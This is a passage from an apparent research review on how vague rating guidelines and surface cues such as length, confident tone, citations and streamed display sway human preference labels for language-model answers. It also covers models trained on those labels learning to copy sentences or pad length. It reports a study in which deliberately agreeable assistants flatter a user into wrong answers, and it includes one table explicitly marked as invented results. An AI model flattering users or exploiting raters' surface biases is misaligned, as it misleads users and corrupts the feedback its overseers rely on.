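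The significance tests overstate the evidence from the small experiments because they treat each label as independent. Each person supplied about 50 labels, and one person's choices tend to be similar. The researchers also excluded people who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred a path that hit a sheep, including 33 of the 60 people recruited for the first question experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the group trained in regret. Such uneven exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

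### Stating criteria for written answers

An experiment on a homework site is closer to rating LLM outputs. Frens, Walker and Hsieh (2018), in *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A*, collected 273 answers from 55 users of Brainly, where students answer each other's questions. They had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, score the answers from 1 to 5 stars.

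The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three versions of the task. One group rated quality. A second did the same after reading three criteria, and a third gave a separate score for each criterion. The criteria were that an answer should be appropriate (relevant, correct and complete), understandable, and generalizable, meaning it would help the student solve similar problems. Three workers rated every answer in each version.

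| Version | Average score | Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 3.98 | 0.49 |
| One score, with criteria | 3.78 | 0.57 |
| Separate score: appropriate | 4.19 | 0.59 |
| Separate score: understandable | 4.06 | 0.47 |
| Separate score: generalizable | 3.44 | 0.59 |

Criteria made workers slightly stricter. Scores fell from 3.98 to 3.78, a statistically significant drop. The average of the separate scores was 3.89, a smaller drop that was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Reliability was measured with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when different workers' scores rise and fall together. It rose a little, except for "understandable", where it was no better than with no criteria.

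It is unclear whether the criteria made the scores more valid. Frens and colleagues rated 50 of the answers themselves, and their scores correlated at 0.62 with those of the workers who scored each criterion separately. They made no such comparison for workers without criteria, so we don't know which group came closer to expert opinion. They had also written the criteria, so they were not fully independent experts.

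Clear criteria can give people a good reason to prefer longer answers. An answer counted as generalizable if it explained a method, gave an example or linked to a source, all of which take space. One Brainly user complained of getting a low score for an answer that gave the student what they wanted but didn't include a detailed explanation. Users who saw ratings based on criteria were also less likely to find the ratings helpful than users who saw plain ratings. If the site wants students to learn a method, the longer answer may deserve its higher score, but an analyst who looked only at length could mistake that higher score for preference drift.

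Frens and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues whose results match the theory almost exactly. Workers who gave feedback on designs without criteria tended to focus on surface features, while those with criteria wrote reviews as valuable as those of experts. But the criteria may have helped by teaching novices what experts look for, in which case the original problem was a lack of expertise. The workers also wrote comments, which gave them more room to explain themselves than a choice between two answers would.

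### When people copy the examples

When a guideline includes examples to make it clearer, people may copy features of the examples that its author never meant to recommend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for this in 14 datasets that test how well programs understand language. Crowdworkers had written the items after reading instructions with a few examples.

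For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the items. On average, the pattern appeared in 73 per cent of the examples and about 60 per cent of the items. In one dataset of questions about the duration of events, all three examples began with "how long", as did 88 per cent of the questions in the test set. The match alone doesn't prove that workers copied the examples, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration.

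Parmar and colleagues addressed that problem in a small experiment, asking graduate students to write questions from instructions with or without examples. Ten people responded. "How long" appeared in 68 per cent of the duration questions when the instructions had examples and in 38 per cent when they didn't. In a second task, "What is the name" appeared in 32 per cent of questions with examples and 8 per cent without. So the examples increased copying, although people would often have used "how long" anyway.

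These workers were writing questions, which gives people more reason to borrow a phrase than picking an answer does. Examples could still affect preference labels in the same way. If every good answer in a guideline is long and has headings, a rater might conclude that good answers look like that. The five datasets in which workers used the pattern even more often than the examples did had relatively many examples, so adding examples may not help unless they also vary more. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a varied pool.

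### Instruction quality in ordinary crowd work

Researchers have studied unclear instructions in online work for much longer than they have studied preference labels. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, showed workers screenshots of 135 real tasks from Mechanical Turk. The workers rated the clarity of the instructions 4.1 out of 5 on average, which is higher than the usual complaints would suggest. How well a task specified the data required accounted for nearly half the variation in workers' confidence that they could answer correctly. But confidence is a weak proxy for accuracy, especially if workers can misinterpret a vague task without noticing.

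Wu and Quinn then systematically varied the instructions for a single task. Following the standard advice on task design could affect the results, but workers coped with flawed instructions better than people generally assume. *Enhancing Big Data in the Social Sciences with Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports that, in an experiment, three designs for a task's instructions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was high in all three groups and so left little room for improvement. In a field experiment, however, *Prototype Tasks* (2017) found that tasks produced better work after the people who wrote them had tried them out on a few workers and revised them in response to feedback. Such revisions can change several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from clearer criteria.

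The type of task may explain some of the difference. When a question has a right answer that workers can look up, they may be able to work out what the task's author wants even from poor instructions. They can't do that as easily with a word like "helpful", because the answers they are judging fit several meanings of it. This would make instructions more important for preference labels than for most of the tasks in these experiments, but none of the experiments compared the two kinds of task.

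Vague instructions may also affect labels without drawing raters' attention to surface cues. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) warns that workers given ambiguous instructions may interpret them based on similar tasks they have done before. A rater whose last project rewarded detailed answers might therefore favour detail on the next one. Their labels would then look like a response to length even though their earlier work caused them.

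Careless instructions can also discourage people from trying. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) argues that clear tasks increase workers' effort as well as their understanding, and cites a worker who wrote that people are unlikely to take a survey seriously if its author hasn't. If a detailed guideline reduces the cue weight, part of the reason may be that raters see that someone cares about the result and so check more carefully. An experiment on ambiguity therefore has to keep the apparent care in the instructions constant.

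### Changing the format or the screen

The way raters record their judgments can affect labels even when the instructions stay the same. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data. Each person judged the same pairs twice, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing one answer or "no preference". The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately didn't define it.

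The two formats produced similar agreement between raters, but they often produced different labels. The same rater reached the same verdict in both formats only 60 per cent of the time, about as often as two different raters agreed when choosing between answers (59 per cent). Most of the changes were between a preference and no preference, and the preference reversed in about 12 per cent of cases. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other.

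Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. But nobody judged the same pairs twice in the same format, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency, which can be large. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) asked workers to repeat their ratings on a five-point scale a week later, and the ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points.

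Tang and colleagues asked workers to judge a fairly specific criterion, whether a summary was consistent with the facts in a news article. They compared five-point ratings with a format in which workers picked only the best and worst of four summaries. They measured agreement on individual summaries with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

| Format | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
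|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Best and worst, plus size of the difference | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Agreement on the CNN/DailyMail summaries ranged from almost none to modest depending on the format, even though the criterion was the same. Most of those summaries contained few errors, and raters gave many of them 4 or 5 points. When raters had to name a best and a worst summary, they were forced to look for differences. But raters who can't tell two summaries apart on the facts might all pick the one that reads better, so higher agreement may not mean the judgments are more valid.

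The design of the screen may also introduce new cues. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six experienced raters a tool that highlighted every occurrence of a chosen word in an article and its summaries, expecting it to help. Average agreement instead fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. The new interface also asked raters to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked, whereas the old one, which they had used for six months, asked only for the best. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem.

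All six raters said the highlighting was useful, although one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that the raters felt they should praise a tool their employer had built. The five who used it mostly highlighted nouns and tended to choose words that appeared often in the article. Highlighting these words can help a rater find a missing fact, but it also makes the vocabulary shared by the article and summary stand out, and a summary can repeat an article's nouns while getting the facts wrong. The pilot didn't test whether raters started to favour summaries with more matching words.

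### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments varied how ambiguous a guideline was and then measured how much raters relied on a surface cue in LLM outputs. A brief search found no experiment that did, though one may exist under another name. Experiments on the style of answers don't test this if they keep the instructions fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for example, used the same instructions in its four human studies of structure, jargon, length and sycophancy. Raters were told to pay attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", so a rater who rewarded neat headings could have been following the instructions.

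A suitable experiment would vary accuracy and length separately. For the question about the cake tins, researchers could write a correct answer and a false one, each in a short version and a longer version that adds no useful information. Some raters would compare the short correct answer with the long false one, and others would compare the long correct answer with the short false one. If length has no effect, both groups should choose the correct answer equally often.

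The researchers would then assign raters at random to one of four guidelines:

- "Pick the more helpful answer."
- The same line, with a statement that an answer containing a factual error loses, however well someone has written it.
- The same line, with an equally long and careful passage about how to submit labels.
- "Pick the answer you like more."

The third guideline would show whether raters simply try harder when the instructions look careful. The fourth would show how much raters like length for its own sake. Half of the raters under each guideline would also see a note pointing out the factual error, so they would need neither effort nor expertise to find it.

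Suppose the results without the note looked like this. The last two columns come from the theory section's formula for a rater's choice, with the difference in length counted as 1 or −1.

| Guideline (invented results) | Correct answer wins when longer | Correct answer wins when shorter | Quality difference | Cue weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More helpful" only | 80% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy stated | 90% | 80% | 1.79 | 0.41 |

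Raters give length as much weight as accuracy under the first guideline, but less than a quarter of accuracy's weight under the second. The comparison has to include both columns because a vague guideline might only make raters more erratic, which would shrink both numbers by the same proportion and leave the balance between length and accuracy unchanged.

If telling raters that accuracy decides the choice still reduces the relative weight of length among those who have seen the note, neither the effort of checking nor a lack of expertise can fully explain why they favour length. If instructions help because they look careful, the passage about submitting labels should work about as well as the statement about accuracy. If raters told to pick the "more helpful" answer favour length exactly as much as those told to pick the one they like, the simplest explanation is that a vague guideline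 lets them follow their own taste.

The experiment would need more people than the grid-world tests of wording. In the invented results, length changes the correct answer's win rate by 30 percentage points under the first guideline and by 10 under the second. If the effect of length varied between raters with a standard deviation of 25 points, about 25 raters per guideline would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting this 20-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 100 raters per guideline.

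## Experiments that change the style of the answer

Researchers can also keep the instructions fixed and vary the style of the answers to measure the cue weight, or how much surface cues affect raters' judgments. These experiments can show whether surface cues still matter when the question is clear, as it very much was in several of them, but they can't show that vague instructions cause raters to rely on those cues.

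### What an overall score leaves out

An early example is Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They collected answers from four language models, plus a reference text, for prompts that asked for a summary of a news article, a product description or an explanation of how to do something. One group of paid raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be as the user. Another group marked whether each answer contained any of ten defined errors, such as going off topic, refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. The study covered 900 answers and 4,440 ratings, including quality checks.

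The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and statements that misrepresented the prompt lowered it much less. Four of the ten types had no weight, but they were the rarest.

The raters may still have cared about accuracy. They were asked how happy they would be with an answer, and a user who doesn't notice a mistake can be happy with it. The instructions didn't tell this group to check facts, and the pay gave them little reason to. Raters earned £0.30 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than a minute and a half. Raters also agreed less about false statements (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and noisy error labels make errors look less important than they are. The vague question, the time needed to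 check facts and the noisy labels could therefore explain the low weight about equally well.

The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, which correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than did the scores of people who hadn't seen the list of error types. Naming the criteria may have led raters to consider them, which would support the idea that vague instructions matter. But a rater who dislikes an answer may also find more faults in it, which would strengthen the correlations.

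One of the quality checks suggests that raters let a response's relevance affect their judgments of its accuracy and consistency. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is off topic but no more likely to contain false statements. Raters correctly scored it below the other answer more than 97 per cent of the time, and correctly marked it down for relevance but not for repetition or formatting. However, they also marked it as false and self-contradictory more often, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

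Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect from a bad first impression. Some raters may instead have misunderstood the rating question, since an accurate recipe for sloe gin is, in a sense, an incorrect answer to someone who asked how to knit a scarf. If so, the criterion was still somewhat ambiguous even though it had been defined.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In their second study, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. The study had 1,500 answers and 7,200 ratings. Separate groups of raters scored overall quality, marked seven types of error, and rated how assertive and how complex each answer was.

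Overall quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These figures don't show which causes which, since a good answer may sound assertive because it is good. The cautious answers received the lowest scores, but the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, which would have lowered their scores whatever the tone.

The comparison with an outside standard is more informative. The researchers labelled a sample of 300 answers themselves and compared their labels with the raters'. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

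| Hidden instruction to the model | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error | Raters' figure as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Raters found fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, even though the researchers found more. Raters reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, but they overlooked more repetition in the complex ones.

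The raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers even though their instructions made clear that accuracy counted. They had a definition of a factual error, a separate yes-or-no question about it, and an instruction to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Unclear instructions therefore can't be the only cause of preference drift, and a clearly worded criterion doesn't prevent it by itself.

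Limited time could explain part of the result. Raters who marked errors earned £0.60 per pair, which at the median rate of pay meant less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in two answers. With so little time, they had to choose which claims to check, and they may have thought confident claims needed less checking.

A lack of expertise is a weaker explanation for why raters also missed statements that misrepresented the prompt, because they could have found these by comparing two texts on the screen. Raters reported this error in 8.5 per cent of cautious answers and 2.6 per cent of assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6 and 19.3 per cent respectively.

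The reference labels are a weak point. The percentages imply that the researchers found only about six factual errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues also accept that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

A more serious problem is that the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters may therefore have had more claims to check in assertive answers in the same amount of time, and may have missed more errors for that reason alone.

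### Changing only a few words

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem by replacing individual words. They took explanations an AI model had given for moral judgments about a picture and a short scenario, and made hedged versions with words such as "might" and "perhaps" and confident versions with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". They also planted errors in some of the explanations. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and answered a clear question about whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

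| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone lowered the share of workers who reported an error by about 10 percentage points compared with the hedged tone. The averages seem to include explanations with no planted error, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

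Workers reported more errors in the hedged version, even though hedging makes a claim weaker and harder to call false. Changing "definitely" to "might" in "the tins definitely hold the same amount", for example, weakens the claim as well as the tone. The tone therefore probably affected how carefully workers read, or how willing they were to object.

Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone. This matters for preference labels because choosing an answer is more like agreeing with a verdict than looking for mistakes. But most people already have their own view on a moral question, and a few confident words may not be enough to change it. Tone may have more influence on questions they know little about.

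Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people the answers that language models had given to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The explanations came in three lengths and expressed three levels of certainty. The shortest, at about nine words, stated only the answer and the level of certainty. The longest ran to between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model.

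People were more confident in an answer when it came with a longer explanation. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they had the same effect. But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who saw long explanations would rate the right one higher about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for people who saw only the bare statement and 50 per cent for guessing.

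A lack of expertise could explain this effect of length, but vague instructions can't, since the question was simply whether the answer was correct. When participants overrode the model's choice on an exam question, they were right only 33 per cent of the time. Longer explanations also contained reasons, and someone who can't judge those reasons might sensibly take their presence as a sign of knowledge.

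Expressed certainty also had a strong effect, but relying on it is not always a mistake. In the full experiment, it misled people because the models expressed high or low certainty on request, whatever their internal estimate that the answer was right. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the ratings where the wording matched that estimate, people's confidence followed the accuracy of the answers much more closely.

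*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also found that hedging can be useful. Participants read messages from a "worker" who was following instructions to place puzzle pieces, and judged whether the worker had placed them correctly. The four main versions had 42 participants each.

| Type of message | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Gap between ratings of correct and incorrect moves |
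|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| More detailed | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 27.7 |

Workers had placed only 36 per cent of the pieces correctly in these tasks, so the lower ratings were probably more accurate. Detailed messages made people more sceptical here, unlike the longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which made people more confident. This may be because participants could compare a detailed message with the instruction the worker had received, while most people can't check an explanation of an unfamiliar exam question. If so, the effect of length depends on whether the added text gives raters something they can check.

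Length is also difficult to change on its own. *JudgmentBench* (2026) rewrote pairs of answers to reverse which was longer, but the rewriting might also have changed their quality. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), adapting answers to the user's background added 21 words, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of personal relevance from that of length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French website, concludes that only an experiment that keeps content fixed could show whether formatting is part of an answer's quality or a separate influence on voters.

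### When the text is identical

The same website, compar:IA, has since provided a test in which the wording did not differ. The site belongs to the French government and lets visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous AI models. Normally each answer appears gradually as the model writes it. From March 2026, when a visitor asked something that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer or showed the stored one all at once.

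Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found that showing a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points compared with a new answer to the same prompt, excluding ties. The 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways won 57 per cent of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29 per cent when they appeared at once. Visitors also called these texts superficial, incomplete or incorrect more often when they appeared at once.

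By the formula in the theory section, a fall from 57 to 29 per cent corresponds to a cue contribution of about 1.2. In that section's example, a contribution of 0.8 was enough to mislead a large panel.

Both comparisons have a weakness. The comparison within a prompt uses the random draw, but the stored and new answers could differ in wording. The comparison of identical texts removes that difference, but the site had shown every stored text gradually before replaying it, so the rival models may have changed in the meantime. Both comparisons show an effect in the same direction, and it is large.

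The site's designers had expected faster answers to seem better, not worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may give credit for work they can see, or that text that appears gradually may be easier to follow. Waiting alone didn't help, since gradually appearing answers won no more votes when heavy traffic slowed them down.

Some visitors may enjoy watching an answer unfold, and a vote for that reason would express a real preference. But that preference doesn't explain why they called the same words incorrect more often, which looks like a halo effect. Since compar:IA is a public site where visitors vote as they like, the result doesn't show whether raters with a strict guideline would react the same way.

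Citations are another feature that researchers can add without changing the text. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to each put ten questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations. The researchers found the citations by web search after the chatbot had written its answer, and for some participants they replaced these citations with random links from other people's questions.

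People trusted answers more when they included citations, even random links, though relevant links raised trust more. Five citations did not raise trust more than one. Participants could see where a link led by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked a random link, they trusted the answer about as much as one without citations (7.55 against 7.73). The people who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with, so checking may not be what removed the extra trust. The analysis also overstates the evidence by treating each person's ten ratings as independent.

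This finding complicates the argument about the effort of checking. People rarely looked at the address of a link, even though it takes only a second or so. Making checks easier may therefore have little effect unless raters also have a reason to make them.

Some surface cues have little effect on people. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added one of four kinds of marker, including appeals to authority and to popularity, to answers without changing their main text. An LLM judge lowered its scores by an average of 0.57 to 1.56 points, depending on the marker. Human raters' scores moved by less than 0.30 points, in a statistical test designed to show that any effect was small, not merely to look for one. People may find it easy to ignore a phrase that plainly has nothing to do with quality, but they are less likely to suspect that the speed at which text appears on the screen is influencing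 them.

### When "helpful" means two things

In the experiments on tone and length, researchers could identify the right answer, but it is harder to say how a rater should judge helpfulness. An experiment at Microsoft Research illustrates this difficulty, although it changed how an AI writing assistant worked and not just the style of its answers.

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 people to write two business briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts before it wrote a draft, while the others used an ordinary chat window. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

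An LLM judge rated the first brief 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, or 0.29 standard deviations, with the extra planning. A smaller advantage remained in the second brief. Yet people who used the planning version rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the task more demanding.

"Helpful" could mean that the assistant made the work easier or that it made the result better. If it meant easier work, the lower rating was correct. The planning version took people 28 minutes on average, compared with 16 for the others, and someone who spent that extra time on a slightly better brief could reasonably call the assistant less helpful. If it meant a better result, the rating was wrong, but participants noticed the extra effort and couldn't compare their brief with the one they would have written using the ordinary version.

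A clearer question would therefore solve only part of the problem. Asking separately about ease and about the quality of the brief would show which meaning people had in mind, but it wouldn't tell them how good their brief was. The experiment asked only one question about helpfulness, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis, so the result is best read as an illustration.

In the same study, the LLM judge at first gave higher scores to briefs with more headings, which the planning version tended to produce, so the researchers removed all formatting before it scored them again. Human raters judged 107 of the briefs with their formatting intact. They saw a much larger benefit from planning than the judge did in the same briefs (0.44 points against 0.07) and, unlike the judge, rated the planned briefs as better organised. The headings may have swayed the human raters, or they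 may have made the briefs easier to use. The researchers did not ask people to rate the plain versions, which would have helped to separate the effect of the headings from other differences between the human raters and the judge.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar gap between ratings and results. They gave each person one of four versions of an assistant: one that put accuracy first, two that were agreeable to different degrees, and one with no special instructions. In a benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6 per cent, and the most agreeable version 8.7 per cent. But people found the accuracy-first version less satisfying and less respectful than the other three. Among the 198 people who used the assistants to improve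 emails, the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

Neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, despite the extra flattery. The accuracy-first version differed in content as well as style, because its instructions told it to point out problems and to disagree where appropriate. The users also answered specific questions about satisfaction and respect, and someone whom the assistant had just contradicted may have answered them honestly. A developer who then treats satisfaction as a measure of accuracy is misusing those answers.

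## Records of labelling projects and analyses of released preference data

Some AI companies have published the instructions they gave raters and what the raters favored. Some have also released the labels, so other researchers can look for patterns in them. This evidence comes from working projects with tens of thousands of comparisons, so it is more realistic than an experiment with ten people per group. But nobody assigned guidelines to raters at random, so it is weaker evidence of what caused the patterns.

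### Summaries that copied

Raters in an early OpenAI project rewarded summaries that copied from the source text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters hired through the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles.

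Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the articles. An even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of each text, beat the model on 55 per cent of posts and 60 per cent of articles.

The guideline for Reddit posts described a good summary as one that was "useful and a good summary in general", stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad summary included information that wasn't in the text. For news articles, raters also had to penalize quotations that didn't match the article word for word. Neither version mentioned copying, but both gave raters a reason to favour it, since a copied sentence adds no new information and its quotations are always exact.

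Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each of two models. The copying model produced 26 accurate Reddit summaries and 29 accurate news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. A rater who cared about accuracy could have chosen the copied text for that reason.

Raters preferred copied text to the human-written summaries, but accuracy doesn't explain why, because the researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate too and captured the overall message better. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post about the project, suggests that raters wanted to work quickly and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

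This rule is a guess based on what the raters chose. If it is right, they probably followed it both because spotting a copied sentence takes less effort than judging what a summary leaves out and because the guideline didn't list copying as a fault. Adding a line about copying to the guideline, while keeping the pay and task the same, would have shown how much the guideline mattered.

The researchers also picked the best option themselves for samples of comparisons from two tasks, and compared their picks with the raters'. One task was the Reddit summaries. In the other, raters had to choose the "most positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a book. Each comparison had four options, so guessing would produce 25 per cent agreement.

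| Who made the same choice | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A rater and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

If raters shared the researchers' standard but made random mistakes, they should match the researchers more often than they match each other, because the researchers were more consistent. The ratings of happy continuations fit that pattern. On summaries, raters matched each other more often than they matched the researchers, as one would expect if the raters had a shared standard of their own. This difference could still be chance, since the figures for raters and researchers have a margin of about 5 points. The paper's main text also gives 46 per cent, not 38, for agreement between researchers and raters on summaries.

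An earlier version of the project asked raters for scores from 1 to 10, and those scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the model's changing outputs. Such drift needn't favour any surface cue, because a rater who has become used to better summaries may just give the next one a lower mark.

The copying went unnoticed partly because raters had to return labels within about half an hour, which made quality control difficult. Scale screened freelancers by comparing their choices with labels that several trusted raters agreed on. If the trusted raters also looked for copying, this screening would have kept the freelancers who did the same. The final evaluation also used raters from Scale, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous" because it can show only that a model pleases its raters. They conclude that it would be better to design less ambiguous tasks, such as asking raters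 to describe what is wrong with a summary.

### Closer work with the raters

OpenAI changed how it worked with raters in its 2020 follow-up project. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters in the earlier project had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. For the new project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. The researchers read many summaries themselves to settle on a definition of quality, then explained it to the raters and answered questions in a chat room and on video calls.

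*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper on the project, adds that for some comparisons raters immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

Raters still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. Raters preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent after the researchers controlled for length. In the theory section's formula, this is a fall from 0.85 to 0.62, so length contributed about 0.23. That is much less than the 0.8 in the section's example, but most raters seem to have shared the preference for length.

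Raters may have preferred longer summaries because these can cover more of the original post. OpenAI notes that people trade off conciseness and coverage differently, and that the right length depends on what a summary is for. Some of the 0.23 may therefore reflect quality that the researchers wanted. Undefined criteria and piece-rate pay can't easily explain the preference, because the researchers had dealt with both, although raters still had to work at a minimum speed.

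Hiring, pay, feedback and the models all changed along with the definition between the two projects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of clearer instructions. OpenAI warned against using researchers' labels as the standard for more complex tasks, where people may disagree about what a model should do.

### "Helpful" as raters understood it

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers say they asked raters to choose the "more helpful and honest response" and "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what "helpful" meant. In a passage quoted by Buyl and colleagues, they hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. But pooling many raters' choices cancels out only the biases that differ between them, so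 a bias that most of them share stays in the data.

Anthropic's researchers judged raters mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, rather than by their choices, because the conversations were easy to assess. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also be better at judging answers. They were using a visible feature in place of one that was hard to check, much as a rater does when judging an answer by its length.

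The guideline was specific on one point, honesty. Raters learned that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The researchers presume that this is why their models became somewhat more honest. If so, one plain rule can have an effect even beside a very open question, but confirming this would require comparing these raters with others who never saw the rule.

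Buyl and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting InstructGPT raters was how often they agreed with the company's researchers. Selecting for agreement should bring the labels closer to the researchers' standard, including any preference they have for longer responses.

### Which principles raters put first

Anthropic released its labels as a dataset called HH-RLHF. Buyl and colleagues used the harmlessness part to work out what raters had given weight to. For each pair of answers, they had GPT-4o judge which one better followed each of their 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty. When two principles favoured different answers, the human label showed which principle the rater had sided with. The researchers counted these wins to rank the principles, much as chess ratings rank players by their results.

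When principles conflicted, raters sided most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They sided least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. They did not favour any principle in every conflict, but the overall order makes sense for data about avoiding harm. Although raters relied on their own intuitions, their labels as a whole followed the purpose of the task, which counts against the idea that a loose guideline leaves raters with only surface cues.

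The other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has separate labels for the better answer overall, the more helpful answer and the safer answer, so a broad criterion can be compared with two narrower ones. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles once for each type of label and counted how many pairs of principles changed order. The overall ranking differed from the helpfulness ranking on 25.6 per cent of pairs and from the safety ranking on 32.1 per cent. The labels therefore reflected a different balance of principles when the criterion named a specific quality. The overall labels look slightly closer to helpfulness than to safety, but both figures have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

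When the principles all favoured the same response, labels for a specific quality did not follow them much more closely than overall labels did. Safety labels contradicted the principles 14.0 per cent of the time, compared with 14.4 per cent for overall labels, and helpfulness labels did so 20.0 per cent of the time. These figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles.

The method could be used to measure surface cues, although this analysis doesn't do so. Buyl and colleagues mention "maximize output length" as an example of a principle that a program can check by counting characters. If that principle were on the list, the ranking would show how often raters chose the longer answer when another principle, such as rejecting conspiracy theories, favoured the shorter one. The most revealing pairs might be those in which none of the 21 principles favours either answer, because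 the rater must choose on some other basis.

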